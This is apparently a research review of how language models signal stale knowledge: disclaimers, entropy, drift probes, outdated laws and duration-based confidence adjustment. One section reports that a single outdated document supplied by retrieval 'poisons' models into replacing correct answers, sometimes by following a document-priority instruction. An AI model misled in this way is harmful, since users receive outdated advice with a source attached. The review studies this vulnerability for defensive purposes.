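Disclaimers from GPT-5 and GPT-4o separate right from wrong answers about equally well. If a disclaimer counts as a warning of a wrong answer, the published rates imply an AUROC of about 0.73 for GPT-5, 0.70 for GPT-4o, 0.65 for Llama and 0.58 for DeepSeek. A disclaimer from GPT-4o still deserves more weight from a reader than one from GPT-5, mainly because GPT-4o is wrong more often. GPT-4o gets 83% of claimed facts right and 34% of disclaimed ones, so about two in three of its disclaimers mark a wrong answer, compared with about two in five of GPT-5's.

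### Claims that outlast the knowledge

Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on these facts falls to chance after the second quarter of 2021, but the model keeps claiming to know them until the first quarter of 2023, seven quarters later. Its claims end closer than its accuracy does to December 2023, the cutoff that Meta states and the model gives when asked. A user who takes the absence of a disclaimer as reassurance will be misled about facts from those seven quarters.

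Llama's knowledge of other subjects may extend closer to Meta's date. Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, gave the closely related Llama 3.1 70B a series of past dates and asked for the direction of the market outcome that followed each one. The model kept offering outcomes for dates until December 2023, and its direction was right for 68% of the months before then. Llama may have a general idea of how 2022 and 2023 went, enough to recall that a market fell but not an exact monthly figure, and may base its claims to know a figure on that general idea. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it would fit Llama's results on the economic series, where it claims to know 53% of the values and gets 32% right.

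Llama's seven-quarter delay is fairly robust, since it is still six or seven quarters with a looser threshold for when knowledge and claims end. GPT-4o's delay is less certain, because the looser threshold increases it from one quarter to six.

The two small models, from Alibaba's Qwen family, claim to know about 70% of the facts but answer 36% or 37% correctly, not far above guessing. Their accuracy stays near chance for the whole period, yet they keep claiming to know the facts until 2024. Qwen3-8B is right on 38% of the facts it claims to know and 31% of those it says it doesn't, so the presence or absence of a disclaimer is little help in judging whether its answer is right.

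### Telling a model that it is an earlier date

The fourth prompt, with the assumed date, nearly eliminates GPT-5's claims to know the outcome, which fall from 39% to 1%. Its accuracy barely changes, from 76% to 75%. Claims fall from 33% to 4% for GPT-4o and from 63% to zero for Llama, also with almost no change in accuracy. DeepSeek's claims instead rise from 37% to 46%.

GPT-5 follows the instruction correctly in one respect when it chooses "I do not know the outcome", because nobody knew the June inflation rate on 31 May 2023. But a model that really answered as of that date would also give a value that people might have predicted then, and it would often be wrong. GPT-5 labels 99% of its answers inside the knowledge window as predictions, and 82% of these are correct. After the window, where it actually has to predict, its accuracy is 39%.

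Instructions can have some effect on the answers themselves. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to use only knowledge from before January 2023 and asked for probabilities on yes-or-no questions from forecasting tournaments. Some questions had been settled before the models' cutoffs and others afterwards. If the instruction had fully worked, the models would have scored equally well on both groups. It closed 48% of the difference in Brier scores.

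The two results are compatible. A model that remembers an outcome can lower its stated probability from 99% to 80%, which worsens its Brier score, and still favour the right outcome. FinDendro can't measure this change because the model only picks an option. The forecasting study shows why leftover knowledge is hard to spot. When the models were asked to reason step by step under the same instruction, more than 98% of their written reasoning did not refer to later events, yet their forecasts still benefited from knowing them.

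An assumed date can even lead a model to recall information from the wrong period. Jia gave models real monthly economic data with a date that was wrong by 66 months and asked which way the market would go. Ten of the eleven models from 2025 and 2026 gave more pessimistic answers when the false date fell in a crisis, whatever the data showed. In FinDendro, the question names the month, so the model need not infer the period from the assumed date.

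Telling a model that it has a later cutoff may reduce its disclaimers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* reports that GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff is October 2023, was asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023 and replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When the system prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, it correctly answered 15 November. This is a single example, and the researchers couldn't rule out a lucky guess, because in October the press was already discussing a visit.

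Adding a date to a system prompt may therefore change how often the model disclaims knowledge without changing how often it is right. None of these studies tested the prompts that commercial assistants use, where the model is supposed to answer as of its cutoff date rather than a date years earlier. Still, more disclaimers after a prompt change are not evidence that the model has become better at judging its own answers.

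### Newer models, and facts that stay true

The leading models that Qian and colleagues tested all date from 2025 or earlier. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison on five later models, using 1,800 four-option questions about Chinese and American markets from January to September 2026. The models first had to choose an answer. In a separate run, they could reply "IDK" instead.

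GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, was right 53.8% of the time when it had to choose an answer. When it could also choose "IDK", it did so on 96.4% of the questions and got 98.4% of the rest right. Assuming it guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer in the first test, it knew about 38% of the answers, roughly ten times the share of questions it answered when "IDK" was available. Some abstentions were justified, because the questions run past June 2026, when Astra's accuracy reaches its low point. The prompt may also have encouraged abstention. It allowed "IDK" only when "the available information is insufficient", but it supplied no information apart from the question and the options, so a literal reading would justify abstaining almost every time.

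Other recent models are less cautious and less accurate when they answer. GPT-5.6 Terra abstained on 63.7% of the questions and was right on 52.2% of the rest, and GPT-5.6 Sol abstained on 87.4% and was right on 75.6% of the rest. The newer models use disclaimers in very different ways, so GPT-5's figures don't apply to them.

Both benchmarks are limited by their use of multiple choice, since users normally ask open questions. Models can also recall specific figures without a list to choose from. In another *FinCutBench* test, Sol had to state companies' quarterly earnings per share, and an answer counted as correct if it was within five cents or 10% of the true figure, whichever was larger. Sol was correct on 87% of results published before its knowledge began to decline and on 31% of those published after it had fallen to its low level. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025)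 describes an earlier study by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, which found that a model often reproduced past economic values almost word for word, even when instructed to respect an earlier date. Neither test shows whether models attach disclaimers to the answers that need them in ordinary conversation. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that results may differ for claims in free text.

FinDendro also covers only one economy and one kind of knowledge. Its facts are mostly precise numbers, which GPT-5 disclaims more than other facts. The results might differ for laws, medicines or people in office.

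The more important limit for staleness flags is that FinDendro tests facts about past months, which don't go out of date. US inflation for June 2023, for example, will always have been 3.0%. A model that gets it wrong is missing the figure rather than repeating one that has since been replaced. FinDendro therefore can't show whether a model would claim to know an outdated answer, such as the name of a former governor, as readily as it claims to know facts that are still true.

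## Whether uncertainty rises when a fact has changed

An assistant that warns only when it is unsure will miss outdated facts that it is sure about, and there are probably many of these. For example, until January 2023, nearly every text that named the current governor of Pennsylvania named Tom Wolf, so a model trained on those texts learned to give his name with confidence. If its training ended before his successor took office, the change did not make it any less confident.

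Researchers often measure a model's uncertainty by its *entropy*. Before a model writes each word, it gives every candidate a probability p, and

entropy = −Σ p × log p.

A model that gives one name a 90% probability and another 10% has an entropy of 0.33, using natural logarithms. A model that considers ten names equally likely has an entropy of 2.30. *Semantic entropy* is a variant that measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning when researchers ask it the same question several times. Both measures should be high if the training text was contradictory or barely covered the subject, but low if every source agreed until the fact changed.

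### Sorting answers by the name they give

Elbadry and colleagues tested whether uncertainty reveals facts that have changed. They wrote 3,511 questions about who headed a government, coached a team, chaired an organisation or owned a company in a given year between 2010 and 2026. The correct answers, and the dates on which each person or company took over and left, came from the open database Wikidata as it stood on 27 April 2026. Six models answered the questions. They have 2 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and their training data end between September 2022 and June 2024.

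A question counts as drifted if the correct holder took over after the model's training data ended. Software compares the model's answer with the list of holders and sorts wrong answers to drifted questions by whether the person named held the post when the training data ended (like Wolf), had already left it by then (like Tuchel) or never held it (like Bilić). Elbadry and colleagues call answers like Wolf "obsolete-current" and use "stale recall" only for answers like Tuchel.

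The models were less certain about outdated names than about correct ones. Average entropy was 1.12 for correct answers, 1.99 for answers like Tuchel and 2.93 for invented names. But the groups overlap a great deal. A warning triggered at the 80th percentile of entropy would miss 55% of the answers like Tuchel. Of all the answers like Tuchel, 31% had lower entropy than the median correct answer, compared with about 50% if entropy carried no information. Entropy therefore does help identify this kind of outdated answer, but only weakly.

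Answers like Wolf could be harder to catch because nothing in the training data contradicted them. Text naming Tuchel's successors had nearly two years to enter the training data, and its disagreement with older text may have made the model less certain. The paper does not give an average entropy for answers like Wolf, although they are the clearest examples of a fact that changed after training.

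### Reading the model's activations

Elbadry and colleagues looked for a better signal inside the models. While a model computes an answer, each of its layers produces a list of thousands of numbers, called *activations*. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that gives each of these numbers a weight and adds up the results:

P(drifted) = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the list of activations, w holds the weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the total to a probability between 0 and 1. Training sets w and b from examples where the researchers already know whether the fact has changed. The model itself stays as it was.

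The researchers trained a probe for each model on the activations from the first word of each answer. They used about 80% of the facts for training and the rest for testing. Facts can drift only after the training data end, so a probe could do well just by detecting a late year in the question. To reduce this problem, the main evaluation uses only questions about years after each model's cutoff, which lowered the average AUROC by 0.07.

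With the restriction, the probes scored between 0.83 and 0.95. Existing methods averaged between 0.49 and 0.57 across the six models. These included entropy, semantic entropy and several probes that other researchers designed to detect false or uncertain answers.

| Model | Training data end | Right on undrifted questions | Answers like Tuchel | Drift probe AUROC | Entropy AUROC | Perfect error detector |
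|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Sep 2022 | 14% | 190 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Mistral-7B | Sep 2023 | 16% | 58 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Dec 2023 | 18% | 76 | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Jun 2024 | 8% | 18 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Jun 2024 | 24% | 71 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Jun 2024 | 12% | 41 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

The third and last columns follow from the paper's counts of each kind of answer, and they make the comparison look much less impressive. These small models mostly did not know the answers even when nothing had changed. Qwen-2.5 got only 8% of undrifted questions right. Imagine a detector that knows with certainty whether each of Qwen's answers is right or wrong. It would flag every wrong answer to a drifted question, but also 92% of the answers to undrifted ones. Its AUROC for drift would be

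0.08 + 0.92 / 2 = 0.54.

Averaged over the six models, this perfect error detector would score 0.58, while the best existing method scored 0.57. The counts cover every year from 2010, and the share of right answers could differ for the later years used in the comparison. Still, a method for finding wrong answers could hardly have scored well in this test. Its low score is therefore weak evidence of whether it could separate outdated answers from correct ones, as a staleness flag must.

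### Are uncertainty methods blind by construction?

Elbadry and colleagues argue that the failure of existing methods is structural. The weights of each probe form a direction in the space of possible activations. The drift probe's direction is nearly at right angles to those of the probes for correctness and uncertainty, so they conclude that any method based on correctness or uncertainty is "blind to drift by construction".

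There is solid evidence that the drift direction is nearly at right angles to the other two. Its cosine with either is at most 0.14, where 0 is a right angle and 1 is the same direction. Elbadry and colleagues also removed ten uncertainty directions from the activations and trained a new drift probe on what was left. The AUROC changed by no more than 0.007, so the drift probe measures more than uncertainty.

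Uncertainty may still contain information about drift, just as a fever is a sign of infection even though a blood test can detect the infection without measuring temperature. Right angles are also unsurprising here, because each of Llama-2-7B's layers produces 4,096 numbers, and two random directions in a space that large have a typical cosine of about 0.016.

Some of the paper's own results contradict the word "blind". The drift and uncertainty scores correlate positively in four of the six models and negatively in the other two, with values from −0.13 to 0.20. These correlations are small, but most are statistically distinguishable from zero. A simpler comparison uses average activations instead of the probes' weights. In every model, the average shifts from undrifted to drifted questions in partly the same direction as it shifts from confident to uncertain answers, with cosines between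 0.09 and 0.60. Elbadry and colleagues attribute this overlap to other features that affect both shifts, such as unfamiliar names. That may be right, but a warning system could also use unfamiliar names as a signal.

Semantic entropy has a built-in weakness. A model that has learned only one name, now outdated, will repeat it every time someone asks, and a method that measures disagreement among its answers will rate that name as reliable. This argument applies to any fact that was consistent across the training text, and it does not depend on a geometric result.

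### A change the model never read about

It is hard to see how a model could register a change that happened after its training data ended. A model trained in September 2022 would be the same whether a football club dismissed its coach that October or kept him. If someone asked it in 2024 who coaches the club, it would produce the same activations and the same answer in both cases, and a fixed probe would give the same score, even though the fact had changed in only one of them.

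The probe must therefore rely on factors that make a change likely. Some changes are scheduled. Pennsylvania does not allow a governor a third consecutive term, so the model could have learned from text written before the cutoff that Wolf would leave in January 2023. Coaches also lose their jobs more often than companies change owners, and the activations surely contain information about which of these a question concerns. The year can still help, because more posts have changed hands by 2026 than by 2023. A stated cutoff can also be slightly wrong, in which case the training data may include a few of the changes.

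The probe could also be detecting that a model's training data contains little about the latest holder of a post, in which case several names may compete as the answer. Elbadry and colleagues found some support for this by changing the models' activations. Pushing Llama-2's activations along a drift direction lowered the outdated name's score by 3.5 and left the current holder's almost unchanged. Of five models, only Gemma-2-9B showed a large increase in the current holder's score, of about 4. The same push also lowered the score of the model's own answer when that answer was correct. They concluded that the direction reflects competition between possible holders rather than staleness specifically. Removing the direction changed none of Llama-2's 300 test answers, so the model does not seem to use the signal to answer.

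In all six models, the probe gives low scores to former holders on undrifted questions. This rules out one simple alternative explanation, that the probe only detects when the model has retrieved a former holder.

Such a probe can still be useful, because a forecast that a fact has probably changed is a sensible basis for a warning. But if the probe's output is a forecast based on the kind of post and the date, an assistant may not need access to activations, since it could estimate from public records how long people usually stay in such a post.

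### Identical questions to models with different cutoffs

Elbadry and colleagues tried to rule out such explanations by asking two models the same questions about posts whose holder had changed between the models' cutoffs. They then compared the scores from the models' drift probes. Llama-2's data end in September 2022, and Mistral's end a year later. On the 618 questions for this pair, Llama-2's probe gave the higher score 99.8% of the time. Across twelve pairs of models, the figure ranged from 97.5% to 99.8%. Because both models received the same questions, the researchers concluded that the probe must detect something specific to each model.

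However, each model had its own probe, trained on its own answer key, and the keys differ on exactly these posts. A change in March 2023 counts as drift in Llama-2's key but not in Mistral's. Two simple date rules would differ in the same way, without any language model. If one flags every question dated 2023 or later and the other flags only those dated 2024 or later, only the first will flag a question about 2023.

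Rules this crude would fail on questions about 2025, where both would warn. But a classifier trained on the words of the questions could learn subtler patterns. Testing this would require training one for each model and running it through the same experiment. The paper doesn't report such a test, so its result cannot show how much information the activations add beyond the wording of the questions.

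Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, did include a text-only classifier in a smaller experiment on two of the same models. They asked the models about professional advice that had since been reversed, and trained a probe to predict, before the model wrote anything, whether it would give the current or the old advice. On medical questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.63 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.67 for Llama-3.1-8B. The text-only classifier scored 0.41 and 0.55, respectively. On legal questions, Qwen's probe scored 0.32, below both guessing and the text-only classifier.

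The same two models had scored 0.85 and 0.93 in the drift test. Every question in the smaller experiment concerned advice that had changed, so the probe couldn't succeed by recognising the kinds of facts that change. That may explain much of the drop. Another likely cause is the small amount of data for training the probe. The medical tests had only 75 and 81 questions, and the legal test had 36.

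Small numbers limit the larger study too. Elbadry and colleagues trained a second probe to tell outdated answers like Tuchel from invented names, so that an assistant could choose between "this may be outdated" and "this may be wrong". It scored between 0.89 and 0.99. But Qwen-2.5 gave only 18 answers like Tuchel, and a fifth of the facts were held back for testing, so the probe was probably tested on about four of them. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows whether the geometry holds in the largest models. Their four kinds of facts also change cleanly on a known day, as they acknowledge, whereas medical consensus often changes gradually.

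### Choosing between an old law and a new one

Legal questions can test AI systems on cases where the newest law is often the wrong one to apply. China's Civil Code took effect on 1 January 2021 and replaced separate statutes on contracts, inheritance and other matters. With some exceptions, a court hearing a dispute in 2023 about events in 2019 must apply the earlier statute.

*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on samples from 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. The models received the facts and claims of each case and had to say which legal provisions applied. All nine were right in at least 70% of new-law cases and fewer than 25% of old-law cases. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 82% of new-law cases and 1.4% of old-law cases. Newer models still show the gap. GPT-5.6 Sol did best on old-law cases and was right in 41% of them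 at a medium reasoning setting.

The models tended to choose the new version of a statute without checking the date of the events. Missing knowledge of the old statutes doesn't seem to be the main cause, because the models scored much higher on separate tests of the statutes and the rules on when each one applies.

Huang and colleagues then added a reminder to the system prompt, telling the model to consider when events happened, when laws take effect and whether they apply retroactively. The reminder didn't say which version of the law to choose. For four models run on their own computers, they also measured entropy at the points in the written reasoning where the model mentioned a law or when it was in force. All the cases in this comparison fell under the old law.

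| Model | Right without reminder | Right with reminder | Entropy without reminder | Entropy with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 16% | 52% | 0.238 | 0.253 |
| Qwen3-80B | 5% | 46% | 1.148 | 1.185 |
| Qwen3-30B | 2% | 37% | 0.315 | 0.425 |
| LegalOne-8B | 9% | 28% | 0.147 | 0.159 |

Entropy was lowest when the models were most often wrong. Without the reminder, Qwen3-30B chose the wrong law in 98% of cases. The reminder made its answers right far more often but also raised their entropy. A system that attached warnings to high-entropy answers would therefore have warned more often with the reminder, even though more of the answers were right.

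This is indirect evidence about individual answers, because the study compares average entropy between prompts rather than between right and wrong answers under the same prompt. Within each prompt, the wrong answers could still have had higher entropy. The reminder also encourages a model to discuss dates and exceptions, which could raise the measured entropy by changing what the model writes about. Huang and colleagues caution that entropy doesn't show how many legal alternatives a model considered.

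The reminder mostly helped models that reason before they answer. With reasoning switched off, most models improved by only a few percentage points or not at all, and Qwen3-30B fell from 29% to 26%.

The comparison contains no cases where the new law was correct, so a reminder that made a model apply old law everywhere would produce the same gains. There is some reason to worry about this, because when GPT-5.6 Sol went from no reasoning to a medium setting, its accuracy rose from 12% to 41% on old-law cases but fell from 79% to 68% on new-law ones. Researchers would have to test the reminder on both kinds of case to tell whether it improves judgement about dates or just makes the model apply old law more often.

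### One outdated document

Developers often deal with outdated knowledge through *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software finds relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question, as when an assistant searches the web. But documents also go out of date. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HOH*, built a benchmark to measure how outdated information affects such systems, and Ahmed and colleagues studied cases where an old document makes a model abandon a correct answer.

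Their benchmark contains 317 reversals of official advice or rules in medicine, law, software and the policies of online platforms. In 2024, for example, the US Supreme Court ended the doctrine that courts should defer to federal agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes, after four decades. The researchers first ask each question without any document. If the model gets it right, they ask again and supply one that supports the old answer. The poisoning rate is

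wrong answers with the old document / questions answered correctly without it.

Without a document, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly in every field. One outdated document then caused it to miss 74 of the 83 medical questions it had answered correctly (89%). The rates were much lower in the other fields, at 12 of 46 questions in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. The medical figure therefore shouldn't be taken as typical of GPT-5.5's behaviour in general.

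The wording of the prompt also makes a large difference, and the paper doesn't state which wording GPT-5.5 received. On medical questions, a prompt that gave the old document with its year and no further instruction overturned 30% of Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers and 37% of Qwen2.5-7B's. Telling the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew raised the rates to 66% and 75%, but some of those changed answers came from the models obeying a bad instruction.

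When Ahmed and colleagues supplied a document with the current medical advice instead, six open models gave the right answer on at least 86 of 87 questions. The models mostly do what the document recommends, whether or not it still applies.

### Whether dates and warnings help

Ahmed and colleagues tested whether models check a document's date before relying on it. For each of 50 reversals with a known date, they showed the same old document twice, once with the current date set before the reversal, when the document was still valid, and once with it set afterwards. The score was the share of old answers with the earlier date minus the share with the later one. A model that always used dates correctly would score 100 points, and one that ignored them would score zero.

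| Model | Dates only | End of validity in a sentence | End of validity in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

The poor scores in the first column are partly understandable, because a document's date does not show when its advice stopped applying. A model that doesn't know about the reversal can't work that out from two dates. When the prompt stated when the advice stopped applying, the large models used this information almost perfectly, but the small ones still struggled.

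In a separate test, Ahmed and colleagues gave models a medical recommendation, its date and the current date, and asked them to label the recommendation current, superseded or uncertain. Qwen2.5-7B labelled 76 of 87 outdated recommendations "uncertain", but only 1 of 87 current ones. If either "uncertain" or "superseded" counts as a warning, its AUROC is about 0.94. Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated recommendations "superseded", but also 39 of the current ones, for an AUROC of about 0.78.

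Qwen's score is the best evidence in these studies that a small model can produce a useful staleness flag, but it probably overstates how well the flag would work elsewhere. The superseded advice had older dates than the advice that replaced it, so a model could get most of the labels right by flagging anything old. On the web, that approach would also flag many pages that are still correct.

The labels had little influence on the answers. Qwen labelled the outdated document uncertain for 49 questions that it could answer correctly without the document. When a separate prompt told it to follow the document, it got 36 of those 49 wrong. Llama labelled the documents for 53 questions superseded, then got 35 of the questions wrong. The labels and answers came from separate prompts, and the models were not shown their labels when they answered. An assistant built this way could show the user an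 accurate warning beside a wrong answer that the warning should have prevented.

### Assistants that search the web

Elbadry and colleagues describe existing systems that search for information when the model's output seems uncertain. Such a system may never check who the governor of Pennsylvania is, because the model is confident that it is Wolf. Anthropic's instruction to treat officeholders as something that may have changed avoids this problem because it depends on the question, not on the model's confidence.

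Searching then exposes the assistant to old pages. The experiments with documents overstate the usual risk, because the model was given only one document, a single line with a year and a recommendation. A real search returns several longer pages, and one of them may report the change. But if the top result is an old guideline, a search could replace a correct answer with an outdated one, and the user would see a source attached to it.

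Software can filter the pages before the model reads them. Ahmed and colleagues tested a formula that ranks documents by relevance and recency, with a small bonus for text that says it replaces earlier advice. Each search covered one current document and two outdated ones. When the dates were accurate, the formula reduced poisoning by 4.6 to 10 percentage points compared with ranking by relevance alone. In law, for example, GPT-4o's poisoning rate fell from 70% to 61%, which is still high. Without dates, the formula made little difference.

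When the dates were wrong, it never selected the current document in any field, which was worse than using relevance alone. A website that changes the "last updated" date on a page without revising its advice could cause the same mistake.

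## Warnings based on how quickly a fact changes

An assistant can estimate how long facts of a certain kind usually stay true and lower its confidence as an answer gets older, even if it doesn't know whether the particular fact has changed. Unlike the drift probe, this method doesn't need access to a model's activations, and it can flag an outdated name that the model gives with complete confidence.

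*Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) introduced the task of predicting a fact's *duration*, or how long it remains true. For example, "The last Summer Olympic Games were held in Athens" has a duration of four years. The paper's system compares the predicted duration with the time between the end of the training data and the user's question.

### Calculating confidence from age

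If facts of a given kind change at a constant rate, the chance that one of them still holds after t years is exp(−t/L), where L is their average lifetime. This gives

adjusted confidence = original confidence × exp(−t/L).

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model whose training data ended two years ago is 90% confident in two answers. One names the holder of an office that changes hands every four years on average. The other names a country's capital, which changes every 500 years on average.

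- Officeholder: 0.9 × exp(−2/4) ≈ 0.9 × 0.61 ≈ 0.55
- Capital city: 0.9 × exp(−2/500) ≈ 0.90

If the assistant flags every answer whose estimated probability of still being correct is below 0.7, it will start flagging the officeholder's name about one year after the training data end, and the capital after about 126 years. The warning is specific to the answer, although it isn't based on any information about whether the person has left office.

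The adjusted figure combines the risk that the answer was never true with the risk that it has since changed. If the model's confidence in the capital had been only 55%, that answer would also end up at 0.55, but "this may be out of date" would be the wrong warning. A staleness flag should depend only on the exponential part, which is 0.61 for the officeholder and above 0.99 for the capital.

*Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) applies the same formula to web answers that an assistant has stored for reuse. A small classifier sorts each question into one of five classes, from timeless facts to traffic and weather, and each class that can go stale has its own half-life. The researchers estimated most half-lives by repeating searches after intervals of up to seven days, which is long enough to measure how quickly prices change but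 too short for officeholders.

The age of a model's knowledge is less certain than the age of a stored answer, because the software records exactly when it saved the answer. For Cohere's Command R+, *LLMLagBench* lists a developer's cutoff of July 2024 and a last measured break in February 2023, 17 months earlier. If the officeholder's name were that much older than assumed, the assistant's adjusted confidence in it would be 0.38 instead of 0.55.

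### Teaching a model how long facts last

Zhang and Choi took their training examples from two sources. The first was TimeQA, a dataset covering 70 Wikidata relations that change over time, such as where a person lived. They measured a fact's duration from the start of one answer to the start of the next, which gave 11,708 examples. The second source was a set of 24,089 sentences from CNN and the *Daily Mail* that mention a length of time, such as a report that a goalkeeper had signed a 12-month contract.

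They used these examples to train BERT, a small language model from 2018, to complete statements that end in "lasting" and a blank. The regression model predicts a single duration, while the classification model divides its probability among 13 durations, from seconds to centuries.

The test questions came from SituatedQA, a set of real search queries whose answers depend on the date. About 65% of the predicted durations were within three years of the true duration, compared with 11% for a baseline that always guessed the average. The mean error was over eight years, much larger than the typical error, so the worst predictions must have missed by decades. The Wikidata examples were far more useful than the news sentences, probably because their durations were similar to those in the test.

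The two versions adjust confidence differently. With m for the time since the training data ended, the rules are

- classification: adjusted confidence = original confidence × P(duration ≥ m);
- regression: keep the original confidence if the predicted duration is longer than m, and otherwise set it to zero.

The classification rule lowers confidence gradually, like the exponential formula, but doesn't assume a constant rate of change. It also gave better calibration than the regression rule, although the regression model predicted durations slightly more accurately overall. When a model's predictions are split between a fact lasting two years and ten, the classification rule can lower confidence partially, whereas the regression rule must lower it fully or not at all.

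### Better calibration, but little better ranking

Zhang and Choi tested the rules on two question-answering systems trained on answers that were correct in 2018. T5 answers from memory, and DPR searches a copy of Wikipedia for answers. By 2021, 157 of the 322 test questions had new answers, and accuracy had fallen from 36% to 17% for T5 and from 38% to 17% for DPR.

The researchers set a confidence threshold so that the answers above it were 55% correct in 2018. The last column of the table shows the accuracy of answers above the same threshold in 2021. "Duration-based" refers to the classification rule.

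| System | Right in 2021 | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, unadjusted | 17.4% | 0.265 | 0.766 | 27% |
| T5, same reduction on every answer | 17.4% | 0.180 | 0.757 | 31% |
| T5, duration-based | 17.4% | 0.131 | 0.765 | 29% |
| DPR, 2018 Wikipedia, unadjusted | 17.1% | 0.433 | 0.629 | 22% |
| DPR, 2018 Wikipedia, same reduction | 17.1% | 0.259 | 0.627 | 26% |
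| DPR, 2018 Wikipedia, duration-based | 17.1% | 0.235 | 0.654 | 44% |
| DPR, 2021 Wikipedia, unadjusted | 19.6% | 0.370 | 0.636 | 25% |

Calibration error fell by 51% for T5 and 46% for DPR, a little less than the 50–60% reported in the paper's introduction. Subtracting an equal amount from every answer's confidence, while keeping the total reduction the same, achieved about 63% of this improvement for T5 and 88% for DPR, so most of the improvement did not require knowing which facts change. This uniform reduction resembles the notice in the hundred-answer example.

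The duration estimates had less effect on ranking. They left T5's AUROC unchanged and raised DPR's by 0.025. But both systems were already wrong on over 60% of the questions in 2018, and an estimate of how long a fact lasts can't identify an answer that was never true. The paper doesn't report how well the predictions separate changed answers from unchanged ones.

Replacing DPR's Wikipedia with the 2021 copy raised the number of correct answers from 55 to about 63. But keeping the old copy and adjusting DPR's confidence gave better results on the other three measures in the table. The 2021 copy barely reduced DPR's average confidence, even though DPR was still wrong four times in five. The adjustment is therefore more useful for deciding which answers to trust, although the newer copy is better for someone who only wants more correct answers.

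An assistant can also use the estimate to decide when to search. Zhang and Choi had T5 answer from memory unless the estimated chance that its answer had changed was at least 50%, in which case DPR answered from the 2021 Wikipedia. The combination searched for 46% of the questions and got 20.5% of all the questions right, only about three more questions than DPR got right by searching every time. The main benefit is therefore fewer searches.

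### GPT-4's warnings on the same questions

Zhang and Choi also gave the questions to GPT-4, with a prompt that stated a knowledge cutoff of September 2021 and a current date of May 2023. They counted how often GPT-4 mentioned the cutoff or real-time information. The count includes both refusals and answers that came with a warning that they might be out of date.

GPT-4 gave such a reply to 95% of the questions whose answers had changed between 2018 and 2021 and to 79% of those whose answers had not. As a way to detect changeable facts, these replies have an AUROC of 0.58, so they are close to a generic disclaimer. The comparison is somewhat unfair because some answers that stayed the same until 2021 could have changed by 2023. Zhang and Choi also object that GPT-4's replies didn't include how often an answer was likely to change.

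### Sorting questions into lasting and changeable

A simpler approach is to ask only whether an answer is likely to change. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) introduces EverGreenQA, a dataset of 4,757 questions built for this purpose. Most came from users of an AI chat assistant, and GPT-4.1 generated 1,449. Linguists labelled the users' questions as *evergreen* or *mutable* and checked the generated ones. They generally treated a fact as evergreen if it had stayed the same for 20 to 30 years. GPT-4.1 translated the questions, so the dataset covers seven languages.

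The researchers used it to train EG-E5, a small classifier that reads only the question. Its average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.91. Llama 3.1 70B, the best of twelve general models, scored 0.88 after seeing ten examples, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.81. Random guessing would score 0.64. Two measures of the models' uncertainty correlated with the labels at only 0.17 to 0.35, so asking a model whether a fact changes works much better than checking whether the model seems unsure.

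GPT-4o already seems to use something like this distinction. When the researchers asked it 400 questions through its web interface, its decisions to search correlated at 0.66 or more with both the human labels and EG-E5's predictions. No uncertainty measure correlated with those decisions above 0.36.

Pletenev and colleagues then tested whether EG-E5 helps predict if Llama 3.1 8B will answer correctly. They combined EG-E5's score with five existing uncertainty measures and evaluated the combinations in three ways on each of six question sets, for 18 comparisons. The best result used EG-E5's score in 16 of them, including three ties. Both exceptions were on Natural Questions, a set of Google searches.

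The gains are smaller than that count suggests. The best AUROC rose by 0.03 on two question sets, 0.02 on one and 0.01 on another, stayed the same on one and fell by 0.02 on Natural Questions. On its own, the evergreen score had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.52, about the same as guessing. The gains in the area under the precision-recall curve are larger but hard to interpret, because existing methods with higher AUROC tend to do worse on this measure, as if one of the two scales were reversed.

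These question sets are also a poor test of warnings about outdated answers, because few of their answers change. EG-E5 classed 18% of Natural Questions as mutable, and about 10% on average across the six sets. The reference answers are also old. Natural Questions gives Beijing as the site of the next Winter Olympics, so scoring against it in 2025 would mark Beijing correct and Milan wrong. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) finds that larger Qwen models agree more with current search results and less with outdated reference answers, so old benchmarks can penalise the better model.

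EG-E5 misclassified evergreen questions as mutable about twice as often as it made the opposite mistake. Warnings based on it would appear needlessly on questions such as the area of Liechtenstein and be missing from some that need them, such as how many books Stephen King has written. It also can't account for how old an answer is. A share price and a head of government are both mutable, but a week after the training data end, only the share price is likely to be wrong.

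### Estimating the pace of change

*How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) replaced the two categories with twelve, from "within an hour" to "never". Its dataset, RecencyQA, contains 4,031 questions. The best of six models, Gemma 3 27B, chose the right category 52% of the time when given examples, and was within one category 79% of the time.

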